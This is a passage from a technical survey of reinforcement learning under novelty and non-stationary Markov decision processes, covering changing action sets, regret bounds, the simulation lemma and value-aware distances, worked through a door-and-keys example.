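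One remedy is to include the set of available actions in the state. Three actions have seven non-empty subsets, so the four states before the goal in the door example would become 28. With 100 actions, the number of subsets exceeds 10³⁰. Boutilier and colleagues avoid this growth because the value of taking an action doesn't depend on which other actions are available at that moment. An optimal policy therefore needs only one ranking of the base actions for each state, and the agent takes the highest-ranked available action. Q-learning, a standard method of learning action values from experience, still converges to the correct values if each update considers only the actions available in the next state.

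That result holds when the agent stores a separate value for each state and action. *Reinforcement Learning When All Actions are Not Always Available* (Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues, 2019) shows that it can fail when values share parameters, as they do in a neural network. In the paper's example, all rewards are 0, so every value should be 0. The estimated value of moving right is w in the left-hand state and 2w in the right-hand state. Suppose w starts at −5 and the agent learns repeatedly from a single move to the right, after which moving left is unavailable. Each update moves w towards 2w, so w falls without limit.

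Their alternative adjusts the policy directly, in steps that tend to raise the expected return. Under standard smoothness and step-size conditions, it settles where no small adjustment gives an immediate improvement, though a better policy may exist. Chandak and colleagues tested it with each action available 80% of the time. It did about as well as Q-learning at finding routes in San Francisco, where every state and action had its own value. Q-learning was more erratic in a maze and settled on a worse policy when recommending products from a list of 100.

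### New actions that resemble old ones

In *Lifelong Learning with a Changing Action Set*, Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues (2019) dispense with the fixed base set. New actions arrive between episodes from an outside source, and the agent receives a label for each. It doesn't have to search for them, but it has no experience of using them. Chandak and colleagues see very little hope of applying past experience if the new actions can be completely arbitrary. They therefore assume that every action corresponds to a point in a space hidden from the agent, and that neighbouring points have similar effects. For any two actions e and e' in any state s:

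‖P(· | s, e) − P(· | s, e')‖₁ ≤ ρ ‖e − e'‖₁

The left side adds up the differences in the probability of each next state, and ρ is a constant. Let ε be the largest distance from any possible action to the nearest available one, and let R_max be the largest possible reward. The missing actions then reduce the value by at most γρεR_max/(1 − γ)². If new actions keep arriving from every part of the space, this loss shrinks to 0. Chandak and colleagues define ε using only distances between available actions, which can't be enough, because two available actions may be close together while a much better missing action is far from both.

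This bound is too loose to be useful for the kick. From the no-key state, the kick always leads to the goal, and no old action ever does. The left side of the inequality is therefore 2, its maximum, for every old action, so ρε is at least 2. With γ = 0.9 and R_max = 1, the bound allows a loss of at least 180, but the actual loss is 0.1, and no policy can earn more than 1.

Their algorithm, LAICA, learns to guess which action led from one state to the next, and so builds a map of actions according to their effects. One part of the policy picks a point on the map, and another translates the point into an available action. Only the second part needs new parameters when actions are added. They tested LAICA on a maze with 256 movements, a recommender with 1,498 tutorials, and another with 1,843 software tools. In each test, they randomly divided the actions into five equal groups and released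 one group at a time. The better of two versions of LAICA did almost twice as well as either starting from scratch or adding parameters to the old policy.

Dividing the actions at random made each new group resemble the earlier ones, which favours LAICA because it relies on resemblance. LAICA was also ahead before the first new group arrived, so part of its advantage came from learning faster in general. Chandak and colleagues don't expect LAICA to work well when new actions are unrelated to old ones.

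### Missing parts of the state

An agent may also lack a variable that it needs to describe the state. The agent with a grey camera in the first section knew that keys have colours, so it could assign each colour a probability of one half. An agent with no notion of colour would treat "holding one key" as a single state in which the open action works about half the time for no apparent reason. More data would only make its estimate of that success rate more precise.

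In *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness*, Innes and Lascarides (2019) give the agent an expert who knows the true process and never makes mistakes. When the agent's returns fall short of the best possible by more than a tolerance β, or when an episode runs too long, the expert names an action that would have been better, which the agent may not have known existed.

The advice can also reveal a missing variable. In the door example, the expert might say at one point that open would have been better than take-yellow, and later say the opposite. If both situations look to the agent like "holding one key", the advice seems contradictory, so the agent asks what differed between them and learns about colour. It asks a similar question when its known variables can't explain the rewards it receives.

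Every two-valued variable the agent discovers doubles the number of states in its model. In Coffee Robot, one of two test problems, the agent started with one variable and one action, or two state-action pairs. The full problem has six variables and four actions, or 256 pairs. The other problem, Factory, has 774,144 pairs, and the agent started with one of its 14 variables and four of its 14 actions. In both problems the agent converged on optimal behaviour, and it did so sooner when it used what it had learned before each discovery as a starting point for the larger model.

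Innes and Lascarides prove that the long-run shortfall in reward is at most β if every variable affects the optimal policy and that policy always ends the episode. This does not guarantee that the agent will discover every state and action. In Coffee Robot, an agent with a very tolerant expert typically never learned that it could pick up an umbrella, because the umbrella added so little to its reward.

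### What any guarantee has to assume

Some assumption about the unseen part of the process is unavoidable. If M' differs from M only in allowing a kick, the agent has the same experience in both until it discovers the kick, so until then it behaves the same way in both. To guarantee near-optimal behaviour in M', one has to assume that the agent will learn of the kick with probability close to 1. An infinite discovery sum ensures this, as does an outside source that announces new actions or an expert who mentions them. Similarity between old and new actions reduces what the agent has to learn after the discovery, but the assumption is still needed.

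A drop in reward doesn't reveal an unknown state or action either. If both keys stopped working and only a kick could open the door, the old policy's value would fall from 0.9 to 0. The agent could tell that something was wrong, but not that kicking was possible.

NovGrid avoids the problem because its agents' action lists include every action from the start. An agent that sometimes acts at random may then discover a change by chance, but how likely it is to do so still depends on the sum, over all later steps, of its probability of trying the changed action. Suppose the agent chooses at random among four actions, including a kick, with probability 1/t at step t, and otherwise never kicks. If kicking starts to work after step 1,000, the agent is certain to try it eventually, but it needs about 15,000 more steps to have a 50% chance of having tried it. If the probability of a random choice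 is 1/t² instead, the chance that it ever tries the kick after step 1,000 is about 1 in 4,000.

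## What does the theory of non-stationary decision processes cover?

A non-stationary MDP is an MDP whose transition probabilities or rewards depend on time. *Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes a Worst-Case Approach using Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lecarpentier and Rachelson, 2019) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, a sequence of decision times t = 1, 2, 3, …, and, for each t, a transition function pₜ(s' | s, a) and a reward function rₜ(s, a, s'). A switch from M to M' is a simple case in which the functions are those of M up to some step and those of M' from then on.

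Adding time to the state makes such a process stationary again, just as recording which key fits let one transition function cover both locks. The states become pairs (s, t), and action a in (s, t) leads to (s', t + 1) with probability pₜ(s' | s, a). However, an agent that goes through the process once never returns to a state. Over 1,000 steps, the four states before the goal in the door example become 4,000 pairs, and the agent sees 1,000 of them, once each. What it learned about the yellow key at step 17 is not evidence about the yellow key at step 18 unless some assumption connects the two steps.

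To make learning possible, researchers have assumed a limit on how fast the process changes, a limit on the total amount of change or the number of changes, or a hidden variable that selects the current process from a family of processes.

### A limit on speed

Lecarpentier and Rachelson assume that the environment changes gradually. For any two times t and u, and for all states and actions:

W₁(pₜ(· | s, a), pᵤ(· | s, a)) ≤ L_p |t − u|

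|rₜ(s, a, s') − rᵤ(s, a, s')| ≤ L_r |t − u|

This is a Lipschitz condition. L_p and L_r are the most that the transitions and rewards can change in one step. W₁ is the 1-Wasserstein distance between two probability distributions. It is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other by moving probability between states, where the work for each move is the amount of probability times the distance it moves.

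Suppose the lock in the door example wears out, so that the chance of the yellow key failing rises by 0.01 per step, and suppose any two states are 1 apart. At each step, 0.01 of the probability moves from the goal to the yellow-key state, a distance of 1, so W₁ is 0.01 and the process meets the condition with L_p = 0.01. On a grid, W₁ also depends on how far apart the squares are. Adding a 0.1 chance of slipping one square off course gives W₁ = 0.1, and adding a 0.1 chance of landing ten squares off course gives W₁ = 1. Summing the absolute differences in probability would give 0.2 in both cases.

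The expected reward can change a lot even when W₁ is small. Suppose two states are 0.01 apart, and reaching one gives a reward of 1 while reaching the other gives 0. Moving all the probability from one to the other produces a W₁ of only 0.01 but changes the expected reward by 1. Lecarpentier and Rachelson claim that the expected reward changes by at most L_p + L_r per step. This bound holds only if the rewards for reaching two states differ by no more than the distance between them, a condition their definition leaves out.

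Their agent knows the present transition probabilities and rewards, which they call a snapshot, but not how these will change. Their algorithm, Risk-Averse Tree-Search (RATS), builds a tree of possible futures in which the agent's actions alternate with the environment's responses. RATS chooses the action with the highest value, assuming that the environment responds with the worst rewards and transitions the limits allow. The worst transitions shift probability towards the next state with the lowest value. If L_p = 0.01 and the yellow key always opens the lock now, RATS assumes that the key will fail 5% of the time five steps ahead. The agent then takes one real step, gets a new snapshot and plans again. The method takes a lot of computation because a tree that covers d steps has up to (number of states × number of actions)^d leaves, which is about 11 million for five states, three actions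 and six steps.

Lecarpentier and Rachelson tested RATS by placing an agent between two goals, each worth 1, with a bridge to each and holes worth −1 beside the bridges. The right-hand goal was closer. Both bridges were safe at first, and then one or both became slippery. RATS always went left, because a slip on the right could be worse. A planner that treated each snapshot as permanent always went right. That planner did well when only the left bridge became slippery and badly when only the right one did, whereas RATS's returns varied less. In the worst 5% of cases, RATS beat a planner that knew the future, because that planner maximized the average return. Lecarpentier and Rachelson allowed for large changes in the worst case by setting L_p to 1, which lets all the probability move one square in a single step if neighbouring squares are 1 apart.

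Later tests of RATS gave mixed results. *NS-Gym* (Keplinger, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents software that adds changes to standard simulated tasks. A designer chooses which parameter changes, when and how, and whether the agent learns nothing about the change, learns only that something has changed, or also learns the size of the change and gets an up-to-date model. In one set of tests, the chance of moving in the intended direction changed once, to 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8, and nobody told the agents, so RATS planned with an outdated snapshot. On Frozen Lake, a slippery grid with holes, RATS averaged 0.60, 0.88 and 0.97 respectively, the best or second-best score each time. On a bridge task it averaged −0.98, 0.05 and −0.01, while AlphaZero, which combines tree search with a neural network, averaged −0.26, 0.58 and 0.92. RATS's last score had a standard error of only 0.01, which is consistent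 with an agent that avoided the holes but hardly ever reached a goal.

Keplinger and colleagues' results for continuous change only partly support their conclusion that detailed notification generally helps. The average score was higher with notification in 14 of the 27 possible comparisons, lower in 10 and the same in 3, counting three settings of one method separately. On the task of balancing a pole on a cart, the average score with notification rose from 149 to 703 for ordinary tree search but fell from 251 to 204 for AlphaZero.

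### A limit on the total amount of change

Other researchers allow sudden changes but limit how much the process changes over a run of T steps. Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes*, use two variation budgets:

B_r = Σ max over s, a of |rₜ₊₁(s, a) − rₜ(s, a)|

B_p = Σ max over s, a of ‖pₜ₊₁(· | s, a) − pₜ(· | s, a)‖₁

Both sums run from t = 1 to T − 1, and the double bars again mean adding up the differences in the probability of each next state. Below, B stands for B_r + B_p.

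They judge an algorithm by its dynamic regret:

Σ { ρ∗ₜ − E[rₜ(sₜ, aₜ)] }, summed from t = 1 to T

Here ρ∗ₜ is the best long-run average reward in the process as it stands at step t, and E[rₜ(sₜ, aₜ)] is the agent's expected reward at that step. Future rewards are not discounted. The door example fits this setting if the agent returns to the no-key state as soon as it opens the door. The best policy then earns a reward of 1 every two steps, so ρ∗ is 0.5. An agent that keeps fetching a useless key has a regret of 0.5 per step.

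The bounds also depend on how many steps it takes to move between states. *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010) defines the diameter D of an MDP as the smallest number such that, for any two states, some policy gets from one to the other in at most D steps on average. In the continuing door example, D is 3 because an agent with only the blue key needs three steps to hold only the yellow one. It takes the yellow key, opens the door, and takes the yellow key again.

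For a process that never changes, Jaksch and colleagues prove that the regret of their algorithm UCRL2 grows no faster than DS√(AT), where S is the number of states and A the number of actions per state. (Rates here and below omit constants and logarithms.) No algorithm can guarantee better than √(DSAT). UCRL2 keeps the set of processes that fit the data so far and follows the best policy for the most favourable one. If the real process is less favourable, the agent learns from following that policy.

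Old data undermine this method once the process changes. Domingues, Ménard and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Kernel-Based Approach to Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning in Metric Spaces* that the regret of an algorithm that does nothing about old data grows in proportion to T. The usual remedy is to discard old data, either by restarting from nothing at intervals or by using only the latest W steps, a "sliding window". With restarts, Jaksch and colleagues get a regret bound of order ℓ^(1/3) T^(2/3) DS√A for a process that changes ℓ times. If the process changes slightly at every step, ℓ is nearly T and this bound is useless. Ortner, Gajane and Auer (2019), in *Variational Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, replace ℓ with B, which stays small if the changes are small. They also define regret slightly differently, comparing the agent's total reward with the most that any time-dependent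 policy could earn.

Cheung and colleagues show that a sliding window can make moving between states look much harder than it is. Their example has two states with two actions each. One action moves the agent to the other state, the other leaves it where it is, and the two actions occasionally swap effects. Crossing always takes one step with the right action, but an unlucky agent may keep choosing the wrong one. In a window of 400 steps with three swaps, it may have tried one action in the first state 101 times and left once, and tried the other 99 times and never left. Averaging these data gives a model in which crossing takes about 100 steps, although this was not true at any time in the window. The remedy is to widen the set of processes that the algorithm considers plausible, so that it includes some with easier crossings.

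Most of these algorithms require advance knowledge of how much the process will change. Wei and Luo (2021) remove this requirement in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge* with MASTER, which schedules many copies of an ordinary learning algorithm to run for different durations. The copy with the shortest duration always chooses the action. Shorter runs detect large changes quickly, and longer runs detect smaller changes.

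| Source | Growth of regret | What the algorithm must know in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Jaksch and colleagues | ℓ^(1/3) T^(2/3) DS√A | The number of changes ℓ |
| Ortner and colleagues | B^(1/3) T^(2/3) DS√A | The variation in each phase between restarts |
| Cheung and colleagues | (B + 1)^(1/4) T^(3/4) DS^(2/3)√A | Neither ℓ nor B |
| Wei and Luo | The smaller of √((ℓ + 1)T) and B^(1/3) T^(2/3) + √T, leaving out D, S and A | The largest diameter |

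In the table, D is the largest diameter of any process in the run. The last row applies to a single continuing run. If the agent works in episodes, Wei and Luo's method doesn't need the diameter either.

For gradual change, the exponent 2/3 is the best possible. Ortner and colleagues take this from a result for bandits, which are MDPs with one state. *Near-Optimal Goal-Oriented Reinforcement Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (Chen and Luo, 2022) proves a similar lower bound for tasks that end at a goal. The bound is of order (b · SA · h · (Δ_c + b²Δ_P))^(1/3) K^(2/3), where K is the number of episodes, b is the highest expected cost of an optimal policy from any state, and h is the longest time that an optimal policy takes from the start to the goal. Δ_c and Δ_P are the total changes in costs and transitions.

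### A hidden variable that selects the process

A hidden-mode MDP is a special kind of POMDP in which the agent is always in one of several stationary MDPs, and a variable it can't see determines which one. Lecarpentier and Rachelson trace this model to work by Choi and colleagues in 1999.

An agent that knows the possible modes can adapt very quickly. In the earlier version with episodes and γ = 0.9, suppose the agent knows that either the yellow or the blue key fits, and that the lock changes between episodes with probability 0.001. As long as the yellow key works, the agent fetches it first. After a switch, it takes the yellow key, fails to open the door, then takes the blue key and succeeds, for a return of 0.9³ = 0.729 instead of 0.9. That one failure identifies the mode, so the switch lowers its return by 0.171 in that episode and doesn't affect the next, unless the lock changes back.

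The speed comes from the list of modes. If M' is missing from the agent's list, it has probability 0, and Bayes' rule can't raise that probability however often the keys fail. Choi and colleagues also proposed methods for learning the modes from experience, but an agent can learn a mode this way only after it has been in it.

In a hidden-parameter MDP, the unseen variable is a quantity, such as the mass of a pendulum, that affects many transitions at once. *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) studies a parameter that can move by at most a fixed amount per step, and trains agents against an adversary that moves it in the most harmful way. If the agent can see the parameter, adding it to the state makes the problem stationary, and repeatedly applying a Bellman-type recursion converges. If it can't, there may be no optimal policy that depends on the ordinary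 state alone, and Zouitine and colleagues can't guarantee that the values converge. One of their algorithms gives the agent its previous state and action as clues to the parameter.

Keplinger and colleagues describe a contextual MDP as a non-stationary MDP that changes only between episodes, with a "context" that determines the process for each episode. A novelty between episodes fits this description, with M and M' as two contexts. Researchers who know the range of contexts can train an agent on a selection of them beforehand. Keplinger and colleagues compared evenly spaced and randomly chosen sets of nine training contexts. Even spacing worked better when the contexts varied the mass of a cart (0.82 against 0.67 on a normalized scale), but worse when they varied gravity in a task where a car has to climb a hill (0.19 against 0.34).

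### One switch in a million steps

Suppose the keys in the continuing door example swap roles once in a run of a million steps. Before the switch, opening the door with the yellow key always leads to the no-key state. Afterwards, trying to open it with that key always leaves the agent where it is. All the probability moves a distance of 1 in one step, so W₁ = 1. With L_p = 0.01, the Lipschitz condition requires this change to take at least 100 steps, so the switch violates it. Setting L_p to 1 would allow the switch, but it would also allow any change in transitions at any time, because W₁ can never exceed 1 when all states are 1 apart.

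However, the switch uses little of a variation budget. At the step where it happens, the transition probabilities change by 2 and the reward for opening the door changes by 1. Nothing changes at any other step, so B = 3 for the whole run. If the process changed as much as possible at every step, B would be about 3 million.

If we keep only the parts that involve T and the amount of change, the rates for the one switch come to about 10,000 for Jaksch and colleagues, 14,400 for Ortner and colleagues, 44,700 for Cheung and colleagues, and 1,400 for Wei and Luo. An agent that keeps the old policy loses 250,000 if the switch comes halfway through. So novelty is not outside the theory just because the change is sudden.

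For the same budget, a single sudden switch is easier to handle than gradual change. An agent needs roughly 1/ε² observations to notice a change of size ε in noisy rewards. Suppose the best action changes about every 4,800 steps, and choosing the wrong one loses 0.0144 in reward per step. Since 1/0.0144² is about 4,800, the agent can tell what has happened only when the next change is due. A million steps contain 208 changes, which add up to the same budget of 3. The agent loses about 0.0144 at every step, or 14,400 in total. This is the B^(1/3) T^(2/3) rate, ten times Wei and Luo's rate for a single switch.

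These figures show how regret grows, but the actual guarantees are much weaker. Ortner and colleagues restate the result of Jaksch and colleagues with its constants: with probability at least 1 − δ, the regret is at most 65(ℓ + 1)^(1/3) T^(2/3) DS√(A log(T/δ)). For S = 4, A = 3, D = 3 and δ = 0.05, this is about 70 million, whereas an agent that earned nothing would have a regret of only 500,000. The bound falls below the regret of such an agent only after about 7 trillion steps. It also covers the whole run, including the time the agent spends learning M, so it doesn't separately limit how long a trained agent takes to recover after the switch.

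### Assumptions that a novelty can break

In the problem Cheung and colleagues study, the agent knows the states, the actions and the length of the run, and has to learn only the rewards and transitions. Keplinger and colleagues list eleven earlier models of non-stationary problems, and in every one the changes affect rewards, transitions or both. Domingues and colleagues allow infinitely many states and actions, but they still give the agent the whole space and a measure of distance on it. None of this work covers an action the agent doesn't know about, such as the kick.

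The bounds that contain D also hold only if the agent can get from any state to any other, in both M and M'. Suppose that in M' the lock jams for good when someone tries the wrong key. The diameter is then infinite and the bounds give no guarantee. The optimism that makes these algorithms learn would also be harmful, because one failed attempt ends all future reward. Dividing the run into episodes solves the problem only if each new episode repairs the lock. Wei and Luo's method for continuing runs requires the largest diameter as an input, which is hard to know in advance for a process that nobody has seen yet.

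Finally, the algorithms behind these bounds never stop exploring. Many trained agents explore less over time or stop altogether, so they may miss changes that would help them.

### Noticing an improvement

Suppose somebody leaves the door unlocked, so that the agent could open it without a key at every step and earn an average of 1 instead of 0.5. Under the old policy, the agent never tries the door in the no-key state. Its experience is therefore the same in M and M', as with the undiscovered kick, and no statistical method can distinguish the two. *Restarted Bayesian Online Change-point Detection for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (2023) adds a change detector to UCRL2, but any such detector needs data from the part of the process that has changed.

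An agent following its old policy will notice a harmful change that affects that policy. If the yellow key stops working, for example, the agent finds out the next time it uses the key. But the old policy uses only two of the 12 state-action pairs, so changes to the other ten can go unnoticed. NovGrid's shortcut novelties can go unnoticed for this reason.

The agent can check whether the door is unlocked by trying it without a key every n steps. Each failed attempt wastes one step and loses 0.5 reward, so over T steps the agent loses 0.5T/n. If the door becomes unlocked at a random time, the agent takes n/2 steps on average to find out, and loses 0.5 at each of them. The total loss is at most about 0.5T/n + 0.25n, which is smallest when n = √(2T). For a million steps, the agent should try the door about every 1,400 steps, for a total loss of about 710. If it never tries and the door becomes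 unlocked halfway through, it loses 250,000. If the door stays locked throughout, the agent loses about 350 by trying it and gains nothing.

With ℓ such changes, the lowest total is √(ℓT/2), which grows with ℓ and T in the same way as Wei and Luo's bound for abrupt changes. The total also grows with the number of state-action pairs to check. If any one of m unused pairs might improve, and each check takes one step, the lowest total is √(mT/2). This is about 2,200 for ten pairs and about 71,000 for ten thousand pairs, in which case the agent checks each pair only once in about 141,000 steps. The total is higher when the agent has to travel to the place it checks, or when the improvement works only some of the time.

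Algorithms with regret bounds do this checking indirectly. Domingues and colleagues explain that forgetting old data makes the agent uncertain again about parts of the process it once knew, and optimism then leads it to revisit them. Under the schedule that Jaksch and colleagues give for one change, UCRL2 restarts 158 times in a million steps, which is the relearning from scratch that Langley considered wasteful. Variation budgets count only the largest change over all states and actions, so an agent gets no credit for keeping what is still true. A swap that affects two state-action pairs has the same budget as an equally large change to all 12. Domingues and colleagues note that their method could forget data from just one region if the designer knew that only that region would change.

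## How can the size and the cost of a change be measured?

A variation budget measures how far the rewards and transitions move, but not how much the agent loses. Distance, performance drop and regret are separate quantities. The distance between M and M' measures how much the two processes differ, usually without regard to what the agent does. The performance drop is the old policy's value in M minus its value in M'. The regret is the best value attainable in M' minus the value of the agent's policy there. A large change can cause the agent no loss, and performance can drop even if the agent has nothing new to learn.

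### Five changes to the door example

All values in the table are for the no-key state, where the old policy has a value of 0.9 in M. The regret is that of an agent that keeps the old policy. The two size columns give the largest change for any state-action pair. For transitions, this is half the L1 distance, so it ranges from 0 to 1. Variation budgets use the full L1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences in probability.

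| Change | Reward change | Transition change | Old policy's value in M' | Best value in M' | Drop | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key swap: the blue key opens the door instead of the yellow one | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Two-key door: the agent needs both keys | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Unlocked door: the agent needs no key | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Faulty lock: an attempt with the yellow key works half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.082 | 0 |
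| Dropped key: an agent with only the yellow key loses it on taking the blue one | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

The best values in the first three rows are those found earlier for a delta, a barrier and a shortcut. After the key swap and at the two-key door, an agent following the old policy takes the yellow key and then tries the door forever, so it earns nothing. At the unlocked door, it still earns 0.9.

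Let v be the value of holding the yellow key when the lock is faulty. Half the time the door opens, and half the time the agent is in the same position after one step, so v = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 × v, which gives v = 0.909. The value before fetching the key is therefore 0.9 × 0.909 = 0.818. No other policy does better, so the regret is 0. The dropped key doesn't affect the old policy, which never takes the blue key, and fetching the yellow key is still the best plan.

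The old policy's value in M' appears in both the drop and the regret, so it cancels when we subtract one from the other:

drop − regret = best value in M − best value in M'

The drop therefore includes both a loss that the agent could recover by learning and a loss that no agent could recover. With the faulty lock, no agent could recover any of the drop. Balloch and colleagues class both a two-key door and a change that makes actions unreliable as barrier novelties, yet the regret is 0.81 for the two-key door and 0 for the faulty lock.

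The size of a change also predicts its regret poorly. The key swap, the two-key door and the unlocked door all have the largest possible transition change and the same reward change, but their regrets are 0.9, 0.81 and 0.1.

### The simulation lemma

The distance between M and M' does at least limit the cost of the change. In *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, Kearns and Singh (2002) proved the simulation lemma, which states that if two processes have similar enough rewards and transitions, every policy has a similar value in both. They needed it for an algorithm that plans with a learned, slightly wrong model of its environment. The lemma also applies when the model is M and the environment has become M'.

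In their version, for values to agree within ε, every expected reward and transition probability has to agree within some constant times (ε/(N·T·G))². Here N is the number of states, T is the number of steps after which discounting makes further rewards negligible, and G is the largest possible return over T steps. In the door example with ε = 0.1, N is 5, T is about 46 and G is 1, so the probabilities have to agree to within about 2 in 10 million, leaving out the constant.

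Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give the form that most later work uses. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, then for every state and policy:

|V(s) − V'(s)| ≤ ε_R/(1 − γ) + γε_T/(2(1 − γ)²)

Here ε_R is the largest difference in expected reward, and ε_T is the largest L1 distance between transition probabilities. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that the transition error matters more because its coefficient grows with the square of 1/(1 − γ).

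For the faulty lock, ε_R = 0.5 and ε_T = 1, so the bound is 5 + 45 = 50, while the true gap is 0.082. The bound is so loose partly because it allows for an agent that receives a reward of 1 at every step and so accumulates a value of 10. In the door example, all values lie between 0 and 1. Using that span of 1 in the proof limits the error from one step to 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.95. Repeating that error at every later step multiplies it by 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so the bound becomes 9.5. This is still looser than the bound of 1 that follows directly from the range of the values, without the lemma.

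Two things make the bound so loose. We can see them in an exact formula for the gap, which Jamieson gives in lecture slides on statistical reinforcement learning for processes with equal rewards. With a term for the reward difference added, each visit to a state in M' contributes

R − R' + γ · Σ (P − P') · V

where V is the policy's value in M and the sum runs over next states. When the agent tries the faulty lock, the expected reward is 0.5 lower than before. But half the time the agent still holds the key and can try again, and in M that position is worth 1. The second part is therefore −0.9 × 0.5 = −0.45, and the two parts nearly cancel, leaving 0.05. The lemma adds their absolute values and gets 0.95, which is 19 times too much.

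The lemma also assumes that the agent encounters the error at every step, forever. The agent actually starts by fetching the key, and it stops trying once the door opens. The discounted number of attempts is 0.9 × (1 + 0.45 + 0.45² + …) = 1.64, compared with 10 in the lemma, so this assumption adds another factor of 6.1. The true gap is 0.05 × 1.64 = 0.082, and the lemma's figure of 9.5 is 19 × 6.1 = 116 times as large.

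Lobel and Parr trace a different source of looseness. The usual proof lets the process misplace another ε_T/2 of its probability at every step, which soon amounts to more than all the probability there is. They keep track of how much the two distributions over states still overlap, which after t steps is at least (1 − ε_T/2)^t, and obtain

|V(s) − V'(s)| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R)/(1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2))

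For the faulty lock, this gives 9.09 instead of 50. No general bound using only ε_R, ε_T and γ can be lower, because some pair of processes reaches it. In such a pair, the agent earns 1 per step forever in M, but in M' it earns 0.5 per step and has an even chance at each step of falling into a state that gives no more reward. The faulty lock has the same ε_R and ε_T, but there the agent can try again after a failed attempt. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) uses a cap for the same purpose. For an outcome scored between 0 and 1 after H steps, its transition term is the smaller of 1 and H times the error per step. With an error of 0.5 per step, the term reaches the cap after two steps.

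A bound on the gap also gives a bound on regret. Lobel and Parr show that the regret is at most the old policy's gap between M and M' plus the gap of the policy that is optimal in M'. For the unlocked door, the old policy has no gap, but the policy of opening the door at once is worth 1 in M' and 0 in M. The bound is therefore 1, but the actual regret is 0.1. *Model approximation*, a set of online notes, covers bounds of this kind for engineers who compute a policy in a simulator and then use it in the real world.

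One way to tighten the lemma's bound is to count only the errors that matter to the policy under study. The survey describes a version that averages the transition error over the data an agent has collected, then adds a term for how far that policy differs from the one that collected the data. If the old policy collected the data, the dropped key adds nothing to the average, whereas it gives a bound of 9 in the worst-case version with a span of 1.

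### Distances that take values into account

Unlike the Wasserstein distance from the previous section, half the L1 distance does not depend on how far apart the next states are. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, another common choice, is infinite when the two distributions share no outcomes, as Lecarpentier and Rachelson note. It is therefore infinite for the key swap. For the faulty lock, it is 0.69 from M to M' but infinite from M' to M, because a failed attempt has probability 0 in M.

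None of these takes account of what the next states are worth. Lecarpentier, Abel and colleagues (2020), in *Lipschitz Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, build a distance that does. For each state-action pair they first compute a one-step difference D, then add the differences that the agent may meet later:

D(s, a) = |R(s, a) − R'(s, a)| + γ · Σ V∗'(s') · |P(s' | s, a) − P'(s' | s, a)|

d(s, a) = D(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s' | s, a) · max over a' of d(s', a')

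V∗' is the optimal value in M', and both sums run over next states s'. Swapping M and M' usually changes d. The pair's optimal values in M and M' differ by at most the smaller of the two d values.

For opening the faulty lock, D is 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.909 = 0.909. In M, the door then opens and the episode ends. For taking the yellow key at the start, d is 0.9 × 0.909 = 0.818. This is ten times the true difference of 0.082, much closer than 116 times, because the formula is applied along the agent's path to the end of the episode.

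The distance also counts changes in states the agent would never visit, because at each later step the formula uses the action that the change affects most, whether or not that action is good. For the dropped key, D is 0.9 × (1 + 0.9) = 1.71, and the distance for taking the yellow key at the start is 1.54. The harmless change is therefore further from M than the faulty lock is.

Lecarpentier and colleagues also prove a version for a fixed policy, which considers only the actions that the policy takes. For the old policy, it gives 0.9, 0.9, 0, 0.82 and 0, in the order of the table. These figures equal the exact drops in every case except the faulty lock. But computing them requires the old policy's value in M', which is enough to find the drop by subtraction.

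An agent in a new process doesn't know P' or R'. Lecarpentier and colleagues have it assume the largest possible difference for state-action pairs it hasn't tried often enough. The estimated distance therefore starts high, even if nothing has changed, and falls as the agent explores. Their algorithm adds this distance to the old optimal values to get a ceiling on the new ones, which lets the agent rule out some actions without testing them. With high probability, the ceiling is never too low and so doesn't mislead the agent into ruling out the best action.

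They tested the algorithm on an 11 × 11 grid, drawing 15 tasks in sequence from a set of five that differed in rewards and in how often the agent slipped. The agent began to benefit from earlier experience by the second task, whereas a rival method, MaxQInit, needed 12 tasks. The agent did better still when the researchers told it how different two tasks could be. But the algorithm stores its model and starts a new one whenever the task changes, so it has to know when that happens, and an injected novelty is not announced.

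Another family of distances matches states by what can happen from them, regardless of their names. Two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same reward in both and leads to states that are again bisimilar. After the key swap, "yellow key" in M is bisimilar to "blue key" in M'. In both, open earns 1 and ends the episode, and taking either key leaves the agent with a key that works. The two no-key states don't match, because the agent needs take-yellow in one and take-blue in the other. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup introduced bisimulation metrics in 2004 to turn this yes-or-no relation into a distance. Lobel and Parr observe that these metrics can compare processes with entirely different states because they ignore state names.

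Song and colleagues used such a distance in 2016 to give each state in a new task the action values of the closest state in an old one. Lecarpentier and colleagues object that this can backfire. In their example, an agent walks down a corridor to a junction, where it finds the reward by turning up in the old task and down in the new one. The method, on their account, matches the two junctions because their immediate rewards and transitions are the same. The agent then starts the new task by walking the whole corridor and turning the wrong way, and the longer the corridor, the longer it takes to unlearn this. (A distance that also compared the rewards beyond the junction would register the difference.)

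Regret can also measure how dissimilar two processes are. Lecarpentier and colleagues mention work by Mahmud and colleagues that groups processes by the regret of using one process's optimal policy in another. This measure is asymmetric. An agent that learned with the door locked has a regret of 0.1 when the door is unlocked. An agent that learned with the door unlocked never fetches a key, so when the door is locked it earns nothing and has a regret of 0.9.

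### Counting edits to what the agent knows

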